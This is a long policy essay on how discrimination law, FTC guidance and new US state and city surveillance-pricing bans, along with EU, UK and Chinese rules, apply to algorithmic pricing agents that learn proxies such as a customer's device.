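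The public accommodations part of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 covers hotels, restaurants and places of entertainment, but not most shops, and it doesn't mention sex. A law from 1866 gives people of every race the same right to make contracts, so it can apply to any seller. But the claimant must prove that the discrimination was intentional and that race changed the outcome. In the device example, nobody set the price because of race, so the claim would fail in both worlds.

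A claim of intentional discrimination might fail even if the seller later discovered the gap and did nothing. In a 1979 case about job preferences for veterans, the Supreme Court held that knowing about harm to a group does not amount to intending it. According to Weerts and colleagues, most scholars assume that leaving protected attributes out of a model is enough to avoid intentional discrimination under US law, unless someone chose the other variables to harm a group. Leaving those attributes out therefore largely defeats a federal claim over retail prices, although it leaves the $2.40 gap unchanged.

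Housing law is stricter. The Fair Housing Act prohibits discrimination in rents, home sales and mortgages based on race, colour, religion, sex, disability, national origin or whether people have children. In *Inclusive Communities* (2015), the Supreme Court confirmed by five votes to four that the Act allows disparate-impact claims. A tenant would have to identify the policy that caused the disparity, such as letting an agent set rents from device data. The landlord could then argue that the policy serves a valid interest, and the tenant could respond by proposing a less discriminatory alternative.

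Credit law used to be similar. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, had recognised an "effects test" since 1977. In April 2025 an executive order told federal agencies to abandon disparate impact as far as possible. A year later the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which enforces the Act, published a rule stating that the Act does not provide for disparate-impact claims, and the rule took effect on 21 July 2026. According to the law firm Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026), the bureau had already told Congress that it now looks for direct evidence of intentional discrimination. Such evidence is unlikely to exist when a pricing agent finds the proxy on its own.

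Courts decide for themselves what a statute means, so the bureau's rule does not settle the question. Another law firm's guide, Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*, calls it unclear whether they will agree with the bureau. In October 2026 the National Urban League and a Massachusetts housing group sued to overturn parts of the rule, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026), a press release from an organisation representing them. Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* reports that it was the second such suit.

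In January 2026 the housing department, HUD, proposed removing its own disparate-impact rules. The 2015 ruling would still stand, but Lehman (2026), in *What HUD's Disparate Impact Proposal Means for Housing Justice*, points out that without guidance from HUD's regulations, courts would have to decide when disparate-impact claims succeed. The Justice, Transportation and Education departments have dropped disparate-impact rules for programmes that receive federal money, which makes little difference to most sellers.

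### State law and the lenders' objection

Some states have moved the other way. The *September White Paper* (2026) from AFSA, a trade association for lenders, lists Illinois and New Jersey as preserving or strengthening disparate-impact liability in lending, while a similar effort in Delaware stalled. Fourteen state attorneys general said in guidance issued in September 2026 that they would keep enforcing civil rights protections, according to Smith (2026), in *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections*.

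New Jersey's rule of December 2025 matters most for ordinary prices, because it covers public accommodations, which in that state include shops. In principle, members of H could challenge the device price under it without proving intent. But the Mortgage Bankers Association has asked a federal court to strike the rule down. It objects that a claimant can rely on national or census figures instead of a lender's own applicants and doesn't have to show that the gap is statistically meaningful (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*). No judge had ruled by early September.

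| Price | Can an unintended gap be unlawful? |
|---|---|
| Shops in the EU | Yes, by ethnic origin or sex, unless the seller can justify it |
| US shops, federal law | No |
| Shops in New Jersey, state law | Yes, under a rule that lenders are challenging |
| US rents and mortgages | Yes, under the 2015 ruling |
| Other US loans | Not according to the CFPB, whose rule faces two lawsuits |

The association mainly argues that the New Jersey rule discards limits the Supreme Court placed on disparate-impact claims in *Inclusive Communities*. It says the safest way for lenders to comply is therefore to consider race, which federal law forbids in credit decisions. This objection has some force against remedies that need group data. A lender that closed the gap by quoting H and L different prices for the same features would be discriminating openly. Averaging the group out of the price is less vulnerable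 to this objection because applicants with the same features get the same price, although the lender still uses race to calculate it. Dropping a feature that turns out to be a proxy is less vulnerable still.

### Insurers that have to test their own prices

Colorado and New York put more of the burden on the seller. A 2021 Colorado law bars insurers from using outside data, such as purchasing habits, or models built on such data, if the data correlate with a protected attribute and lead to worse outcomes for a group than the insurer's losses and costs reasonably explain. A claimant doesn't have to show intent. But the law might not cover an agent that learned a proxy from an insurer's traditional rating factors, since those aren't outside data.

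In 2023 Colorado drafted a two-step test for life insurers. The insurer would first estimate applicants' race from their names and addresses and compare approvals and premiums by race, controlling for accepted factors. If there was a gap of 5% or more, the insurer would look for the outside data that caused it.

In 2024 guidance, New York's insurance regulator said an insurer should check whether its data or models have a disproportionate adverse effect on a protected group. If they do, the insurer needs a legitimate and fair explanation, and must then search for a less discriminatory alternative that still meets its business needs. In the earlier car-insurance example, direct data on driving could replace part-time work as a sign of careful driving.

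Huang and Hooker note that neither state names the fairness criterion behind its tests, and they read the tests as measuring conditional demographic parity and proxy discrimination. Both states also leave insurers to estimate race, which introduces the distortions described earlier.

Insurers have an advantage over shops in this kind of testing because they learn what each customer cost them. An insurer with group data could tell the group world from the device world using its claims records alone, whereas a shop would also have to vary its prices.

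### When the poor pay more

Suppose H is the poorer half of customers rather than an ethnic group, and they pay more because they have fewer shops nearby. The EU's Charter lists "property" among the grounds of discrimination it forbids, but Zuiderveen Borgesius argues that no one can read it as banning every distinction, since that would rule out higher tax rates for the rich. Making wealth a protected ground would cause the same problem.

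American courts have also been reluctant to read discrimination law broadly. In *Harris v. Capital Growth* (1991), a California landlord required tenants to earn at least three times the rent. The state's supreme court held that California's main civil rights law for businesses did not prohibit discrimination based on economic status, and that claims under it required intentional discrimination.

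Poor customers could instead base a claim on another attribute that many of them share. Suppose 60% of H and 40% of L belong to a protected ethnic group, and that ethnicity has no other bearing on who owns M. Members of that group would be quoted an average of $8.24, compared with $7.76 for everyone else. This gap of 48 cents is much smaller than the $2.40 gap between poor and better-off customers. Detecting it would take about 270 quotes from each ethnic group instead of a few dozen, and poor customers outside the protected group would have a much weaker claim.

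Discrimination law also barely addresses people whom a prediction gets wrong. Zuiderveen Borgesius gives the example of a shop that raises prices in a wealthy postcode because 90% of residents there ignore prices. A student renting a room in that postcode pays the higher price too.

### Whether discrimination law is enough

The argument for relying on discrimination law is that it already covers unintended proxies where lawmakers have chosen to forbid their effects. European courts can disregard the seller's motives, and the California Civil Rights Department similarly argued to HUD, in its comment on the proposed housing rule (2026), that disparate impact is needed even where no one has a hostile motive. A price gap between people who differ only in how much they want a product may not be unjust. A general ban on price discrimination would also catch discounts that let poorer customers buy,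 whereas a discrimination claim lets the seller explain its pricing.

One argument against relying on discrimination law is that violations are hard to detect. Katyal's *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) argues that trade secrecy and the belief that algorithms are objective shield them from civil rights law. Customers rarely know what others paid, and the audits described earlier needed hundreds of volunteers or thousands of postcodes. Even if a claimant in the EU shows that a pricing practice disadvantages a protected group, the claim may fail if the court accepts profit as a justification.

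Regulators could detect more discrimination by demanding records and requiring tests, as Colorado and New York do for insurers. The limits on whom the law protects are harder to fix because they are deliberate. An agent rewarded for revenue looks for anyone who will pay more, including people who are in a hurry, have no other shop nearby or rarely compare prices. A taxi app that charged more when a phone's battery was low would break discrimination law only if the higher fares fell mainly on a protected group, and in most American states the claimant would probably also have to prove that the company intended this.

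## Rules on pricing with personal data

A growing number of laws restrict the use of personal data in setting prices, whichever group the customer belongs to. Some make sellers tell customers that a price is personalised, and others ban most personalised prices. When the New York City Council passed one in November 2026, it cited a whistleblower's claim that a large ride-hailing company charged people with low phone batteries more for the same ride. Smalley (2026) notes in *NYC to bar surveillance pricing as momentum for bans grows nationwide* that public evidence of such pricing is limited.

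### The FTC's draft policy

On 19 August 2026 the FTC published a draft policy statement, which its commissioners had voted 2–0 to release for 30 days of public comment. It covers products whose prices customers reasonably expect not to depend on their personal data, such as goods on a supermarket shelf or a retailer's website. Under the draft, a seller that personalises such a price should clearly disclose that it has done so, on what basis, and with what types of data. According to the FTC, a seller that doesn't probably breaks section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair or deceptive practices. The draft treats insurance and credit differently because customers already expect those prices to depend on the individual.

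Hiding the fact that a price is personalised can be deceptive, because customers who knew might browse privately or buy elsewhere. It can also be unfair, because customers can't avoid a higher price if they don't know what triggers it. The FTC takes no position on whether a fully disclosed personalised price can be unfair.

The draft gives seven examples of undisclosed prices that would raise concerns. In one, a grocery chain charges a customer more for milk because several children live in the household. In others, a hotel charges more to a guest who seems to be travelling for a funeral, and a ride-hailing company charges more to users who haven't installed a rival's app. Most of these customers have an urgent need or few alternatives, and discrimination law does little to protect them.

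The hotel example describes what the company believes about its guest. A pricing agent could charge mourners more without any such belief, for instance by learning that people who book one night at short notice in a small town rarely refuse a high price. The draft's general principle would still apply, because the price would depend on the guest's data.

The FTC concedes that Congress has not given it the power to ban personalised pricing outright. The draft is also not binding, so the FTC would have to prove in each case that a seller broke an existing law. In October 2026 the FTC ordered nine companies, including Uber, DoorDash, Walmart, Target and major airlines, to explain how they use personal data to raise some customers' prices and lower some workers' pay. Their answers could show what sellers do with the data, because the 2025 staff findings came from companies that sell pricing tools,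 not from those that charge the prices.

### Labels and bans in the states

An early labeling law, passed in New York in 2025, requires a seller whose algorithm sets a price with a customer's personal data to display the words "This price was set by an algorithm using your personal data". The attorney general must first send a letter telling the seller to stop, and can then ask a court for a penalty of up to $1,000 per violation. Retailers argued that the label violated their right to free speech, but the law survived the challenge, according to the law firm Loeb & Loeb's *One Fair Price Act* (2026).

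Three states went further in 2026 by enacting bans. Maryland's governor signed one on 28 April (Hunton, *Maryland Enacts First-of-Its-Kind Ban on Surveillance Pricing for Grocery Sales*, 2026), and Connecticut's governor signed another on 27 May (Proskauer, *From Data Brokers to DNA*, 2026). New Jersey's governor signed a third on 23 July. The law firm Skadden (2026) describes it as the first that customers can enforce themselves, including through class actions.

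New York's legislature passed its own ban, the One Fair Price Act, on 4 June. As of 19 November, Governor Kathy Hochul was still deciding whether to sign it, according to *Tish James vs. The Business Council on surveillance pricing* (Clark, 2026). New York governors can negotiate amendments to bills that have already passed, so advocates worry that she will weaken the ban before signing it.

| Place | What the ban covers | Status | Enforcement |
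|---|---|---|---|
| Maryland | Untaxed food in shops of at least 15,000 square feet, and its delivery | In force since 1 October 2026 | Attorney general; up to $10,000, or $25,000 for a repeat |
| Connecticut | Goods and services from retailers and food-delivery services | Signed | Attorney general |
| New Jersey | Groceries, household goods and beauty products | Starts 1 August 2027 | Attorney general and customers |
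| New York State | Most goods and services | Passed, unsigned on 19 November 2026 | Attorney general; up to $5,000, then $20,000 |
| New York City | Retailers and other businesses | Passed by the council on 12 November 2026 | City consumer department; up to $1,000 per violation |

The start date of Connecticut's ban is unclear. The section of the Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-64* (2026) that contains the ban takes effect on 1 October 2026. But *Surveillance Pricing Legislation Gains Momentum as States Wrap Up 2026 Sessions* (2026), by the shopping centre trade association ICSC, gives a start date of 1 July 2027 and mentions a second Connecticut bill on the subject.

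Seattle became the first American city to ban surveillance pricing when its mayor signed the measure in October 2026. The proposal applied to grocers, in shops and online, according to GeekWire's *Seattle weighs ban on surveillance pricing at grocery stores*.

### Would the device price count?

Suppose the shop in the device example is a large grocer that also sells online, so that any of these state laws could apply to it. Their definitions don't depend on what the seller intended or why M owners will pay more. It therefore doesn't matter that the agent found the device unaided, and the laws treat the group world and the device world the same way. The laws also protect members of L who own M, and applying them requires no data on race or sex.

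The seller could still argue that the device model isn't personal data. In Maryland, Connecticut and New Jersey, personal data means information that someone could reasonably link to an identifiable person. A grocer that delivers knows its customers' names and addresses, but if it shows prices before a visitor logs in, it could say it knows only that the visitor uses M, as half its customers do. The New York State bill weakens this argument because it also covers data that could reasonably be linked to a specific device, though a seller could reply that a model name describes millions of phones.

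A seller in Connecticut could also argue that the state's ban doesn't apply, because it covers a customised price that is "specific to a consumer" and the agent charges the same $10 to half of the shop's customers. Maryland defines the practice in similar words, but it separately forbids food sellers to use personal data to set a higher price, according to the Maryland Department of Legislative Services' *Fiscal and Policy Note* (2026). The New Jersey Legislature's *Fair Price Protection Act* (2026) avoids the problem by covering price differences between groups of consumers, including differences based on inferred data. The New York bill covers any algorithm that uses personal data to offer customers different prices for the same product.

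That last definition may cover more than its drafters intended. The language model described earlier could sell at $10 to some customers and $6 to others by opening high and lowering the price after a refusal. A refusal is data about a specific customer, so the New York bill, read literally, could ban automated haggling even when the seller knew nothing about the customer beforehand.

Maryland General Assembly's *Protection From Predatory Pricing Act* also bars food sellers from using "protected class data" if this has the effect of denying a customer an advantage that others get. Because the provision concerns effects, a claimant wouldn't have to prove intent. The term includes information that identifies a protected characteristic by implication or in combination with other information. However, M identifies members of H correctly only 80% of the time, and a court might not regard such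 a guess as identification. The skin tones that some pricing tools can infer would fit the definition better.

### Discounts, neighbourhoods and loans

The shop could charge the same prices by listing the product at $10 and having the agent give everyone without M a $4 discount. New Jersey and the New York bill require the undiscounted price to be genuine, but the $10 price arguably is, since the agent asks half of the customers to pay it.

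Maryland exempts promotional offers, so the scheme might be legal there. It also exempts prices for customers who agree to provide personal data in exchange. In Connecticut, a discount must have published terms that any customer can meet, go to a broad group such as students, or come through a loyalty programme. The shop would therefore have to announce that customers get $4 off unless they use M. M owners could then borrow other devices, and if enough did, the $10 price would no longer be profitable.

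The New York State Senate bill *An Act to amend the general business law* (2025) would rule out the scheme altogether. It lists the personal data a seller may use for discounts. A shop may reward members of a loyalty programme, or people who volunteer that they are, for example, veterans or teachers, but it may not infer from other data that someone belongs to such a group. The shop may also use a customer's purchase history with it, as long as it discloses this and doesn't combine the history with other data.

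Prices that vary by place are harder to regulate. Maryland allows different prices where supply or demand differs between locations. In the New York bill, location doesn't count as personal data if the customer knowingly shares it and the seller uses it to calculate trip costs or assess local supply and demand. But "demand" can mean how many people want a product or how much each of them would pay. An agent that charges $10 in a postcode because residents there accept that price is arguably responding to local demand.

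If the law removes the device but allows regional prices, the gap between H and L shrinks but doesn't close, as in the earlier example with northern customers. A grocer could also set each store's prices from that store's total sales, without using anyone's personal data. A ban on personal data would therefore still allow some possible proxies, such as a store's sales of halal meat.

Insurers and lenders get the widest exemptions. Connecticut exempts insurers, banks and many other financial companies. The New York bill exempts insurers, and lenders whose prices depend "in whole or in part" on creditworthiness. The words "in part" could extend the exemption to prices based on both the risk of default and the borrower's willingness to accept a bad offer, as the prices set by the car-loan agent described earlier were. If courts uphold the CFPB's rule against disparate-impact claims, a proxy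 that such an agent found unaided could fall outside both these laws and federal credit law.

### What a truthful notice could contain

The FTC's draft would require the shop to disclose the basis of its price as well as the data. The shop could easily do this for the device agent by explaining that it uses the type of device to estimate how likely a customer is to buy at each price, which would be true in both worlds. In the group world, the notice would omit that the device matters only because most M owners belong to H, but a seller without group data doesn't know that. An M owner would still learn from the notice that she should try another device.

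A price is much harder to explain to a customer when the agent has many inputs. Shiller's model of Netflix customers used visits to 4,788 websites, and a short notice couldn't identify which of them had raised a customer's price. The seller could truthfully list "browsing history", but the customer still wouldn't know how to get a lower price. The FTC points to credit law, which requires a lender that charges more because of a credit report to tell the borrower the specific basis. The FTC also wants customers to be able to correct wrong data, but this wouldn't help an L member who owns M. The shop's data about her are accurate, and she pays $10 because of how other M owners behave.

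New York's label requires less explanation, so it isn't hard to write even for a complex agent. But the same words appear beside the $10 price and the $6 price, because the agent used the device to set both. Customers can't tell from the label whether they are paying more or less than others.

Connecticut's label for online prices is more informative: "This price was increased by a price setting device using your personal data". The state bans the practice for retailers, so the label matters mainly for other sellers, such as hotels. Sellers don't need the label for a price below the generally available one, so a hotel could avoid it by calling its highest rate the standard rate.

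Suppose a label makes some buyers leave without buying anything. Pricing by device earns $6.40 per customer, and a single unlabelled price earns $6.00. New York's label appears on both prices, so pricing by device earns less than the single price if the label drives away more than about 6% of buyers. Connecticut's label appears only on the $10 price, so the threshold is about 12% of the M owners who would have bought. New York's label is less informative, but it needs a weaker reaction to have this effect. People may react more strongly to the word "increased" in Connecticut's label, though, and neither state has published figures showing which label drives away more buyers.

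### The European Union, Britain and China

EU law also relies on disclosure. Since May 2022, the Consumer Rights Directive has required online sellers to tell customers when they have personalised a price through automated decision-making. Ordinary dynamic pricing needs no notice, but the device agent clearly personalises prices this way. The shop could comply with a single sentence, which wouldn't have to name the device or reveal that the price is higher.

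The EU's data-protection law, the GDPR, also requires sellers to have a legal ground for using personal data, including online identifiers such as cookies, and to explain the purpose. It restricts fully automated decisions that significantly affect people. European data-protection authorities have said that a price high enough to shut someone out of a product could count as a significant effect, but a $4 difference on groceries probably wouldn't. The European Commission had planned to propose a Digital Fairness Act in late 2026, after a consultation that covered personalised prices.

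The UK left the EU before the disclosure duty took effect and has no direct equivalent. Customers there depend mostly on general rules against misleading sales practices and on a data-protection law derived from the GDPR. Home and motor insurance is an exception. Since January 2022, the Financial Conduct Authority has required insurers to quote renewing customers no more than they would pay as new customers for the same policy.

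The British insurance rule suits learning agents because it applies to the price, not the inputs. If an agent finds a proxy for customers who seldom shop around and charges them more at renewal, the insurer can detect this by pricing the same details as a new application, without identifying the proxy. The rule works only because the fair comparison is obvious, which it wouldn't be for M owners in a shop.

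China's 2021 Personal Information Protection Law forbids using automated decisions to charge individuals unreasonably different prices. The country's 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms apply this ban to price differences based on customers' preferences, habits and other characteristics. Consumer regulations in force since July 2024 also bar sellers from charging people different prices for the same product on the same terms without their knowledge.

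The device would probably count as one of those other characteristics. A Chinese shop would then have to argue that its prices were reasonable, and its case might be stronger in the device world, where M owners value the product more, than in the group world. None of the American bans lets sellers make that argument. Telling customers that their device affects the price might satisfy the 2024 regulations, but the price difference would still have to be reasonable.

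### Finding a breach

A regulator can enforce a ban on personal data with less evidence than a discrimination claim needs. If two accounts differ only in device and request a price at the same moment, a consistent $4 gap shows that the device affects the price. The regulator doesn't need to know who belongs to H or what anyone would pay. If it has access to the agent, it can read the list of inputs.

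Regulators and journalists already look for differences of this kind. Smalley reports that Target paid $5 million in 2022 to settle a California lawsuit accusing it of showing customers lower prices in the car park than in the shop. In 2025 a San Francisco news outlet changed a browser's location and found lower rates for the same New York hotel rooms. A random price test could also explain such a difference, and a reporter can't rule that out without repeating the comparison with identical browsers.

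The simple test wouldn't catch the strategy Shiller described, in which a seller sets its public price to suit the customer who is about to arrive. Two accounts that checked at the same moment would see the same price, although the seller had used personal data to choose it. The New York bill seems to cover this strategy, since customers who arrive at different times get different prices, but a regulator would need the seller's records to prove that the seller had used personal data.

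Maryland gives sellers 45 days after notice to fix a violation, and the state can't take action if they do. A shop could comply by resetting the M owners' price to $6. But if the agent still received the device as an input, it might soon charge them $10 again, since it settled on that price within eight customers in the earlier worked example. The fix would last only if the shop removed the device from the inputs.

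Enforcement also needs staff who understand pricing software. Maryland's attorney general estimated that the office would need one more lawyer and one technologist, at about $325,000 a year. The state's legislative analysts weren't convinced there would be enough complaints to justify the hires. Customers rarely know what others paid, so complaints may be a poor measure of how many violations occur.

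The size of a fine matters less than how many violations the regulator can prove. In the example, a $10 quote to an M owner earns the shop 80 cents more on average than a $6 quote. If New York City fined the shop $1,000 for each of these $10 quotes, pricing by device would lose money once the city proved more than one in 1,250 of them. But if the shop had a million customers and the city collected 50 high quotes from volunteers, the shop would be fined at most $50,000 and would have earned an extra $400,000. Class actions, which New Jersey allows, could cover everyone who paid the higher price.

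### Lost discounts and higher prices

Businesses mainly object that the bans will end discounts. In November 2026, the Business Council of New York State, a business lobby, launched a six-figure campaign against the state bill and the similar city measure. It argues that the state bill's wording would stop companies from using customers' data to offer certain discounts to specific people. The office of Attorney General Letitia James, which helped write the bill, disputes this. The bill's supporters say in a New York State Senate (2026) announcement that loyalty schemes and other common promotions can continue if sellers offer them fairly and disclose the criteria.

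The text of the New York bill supports the Business Council on personalized discounts, the kind that learning agents are best at. The home-decor retailer that emails a different coupon to each customer uses browsing, opened emails and past purchases. Under the bill, it would have to drop the browsing and email data, publish the conditions for each discount, and give the discount to everyone who met them. An agent that revises its choices every day could hardly meet the last two requirements. The bill would still allow sales for everyone, student discounts and ordinary loyalty rewards.

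Losing tailored coupons may not hurt customers overall. Without them, the retailer might offer everyone a larger or smaller discount, depending on how many customers need a discount to buy. A union official who supported Seattle's ban argued that grocers use personal data to create "fake discounts", according to a statement published by the Seattle Mayor's Office. Discounts from an inflated list price are worth nothing to the customers who get them, and the New York bill tries to prevent such discounts by requiring a genuine reference price.

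Business groups in New Jersey also warned that a ban could raise baseline prices (Redmond, 2026, *Proposed NJ surveillance pricing ban gets mixed feedback*). The two versions of the earlier device example show when they would be right. If H makes up three quarters of customers, device pricing lowers some prices and raises none, so a ban would make some customers pay more. If the groups are equal in size, a ban would only lower prices. The outcome depends on demand for each product, so a law that covers thousands of products will probably raise some prices and lower others.

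Some advocates support a ban for reasons that don't depend on average prices. *New York Becomes Third State to Pass Surveillance Pricing Ban* (2026), from the privacy organisation EPIC, argues that surveillance pricing harms privacy, exploits people when they are vulnerable, and can discriminate by race. George Slover of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Smalley that customers used to be essentially anonymous when sellers set prices, and that personalised pricing takes this advantage away. A label would not restore that anonymity, because the seller would still collect and use the data.

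Consumer Reports supported Connecticut's ban but recommended tightening it by requiring sellers to publish all discounts and their terms, so that they can't secretly profile customers, and by letting customers sue. A label costs sellers less than a ban and still allows cheaper personalised offers, but customers have to find a better price themselves. That may be realistic for someone choosing between online shops, but much less so for someone whose nearest other shop is an hour away.

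Maryland's ban took effect ten months before New Jersey's will, so researchers could test who is right about prices by comparing grocery prices and discounts in the two states before and after each date. They would need to know who paid each price to find out whether bans also narrow price gaps between protected groups, but the laws don't require sellers to record buyers' identities.
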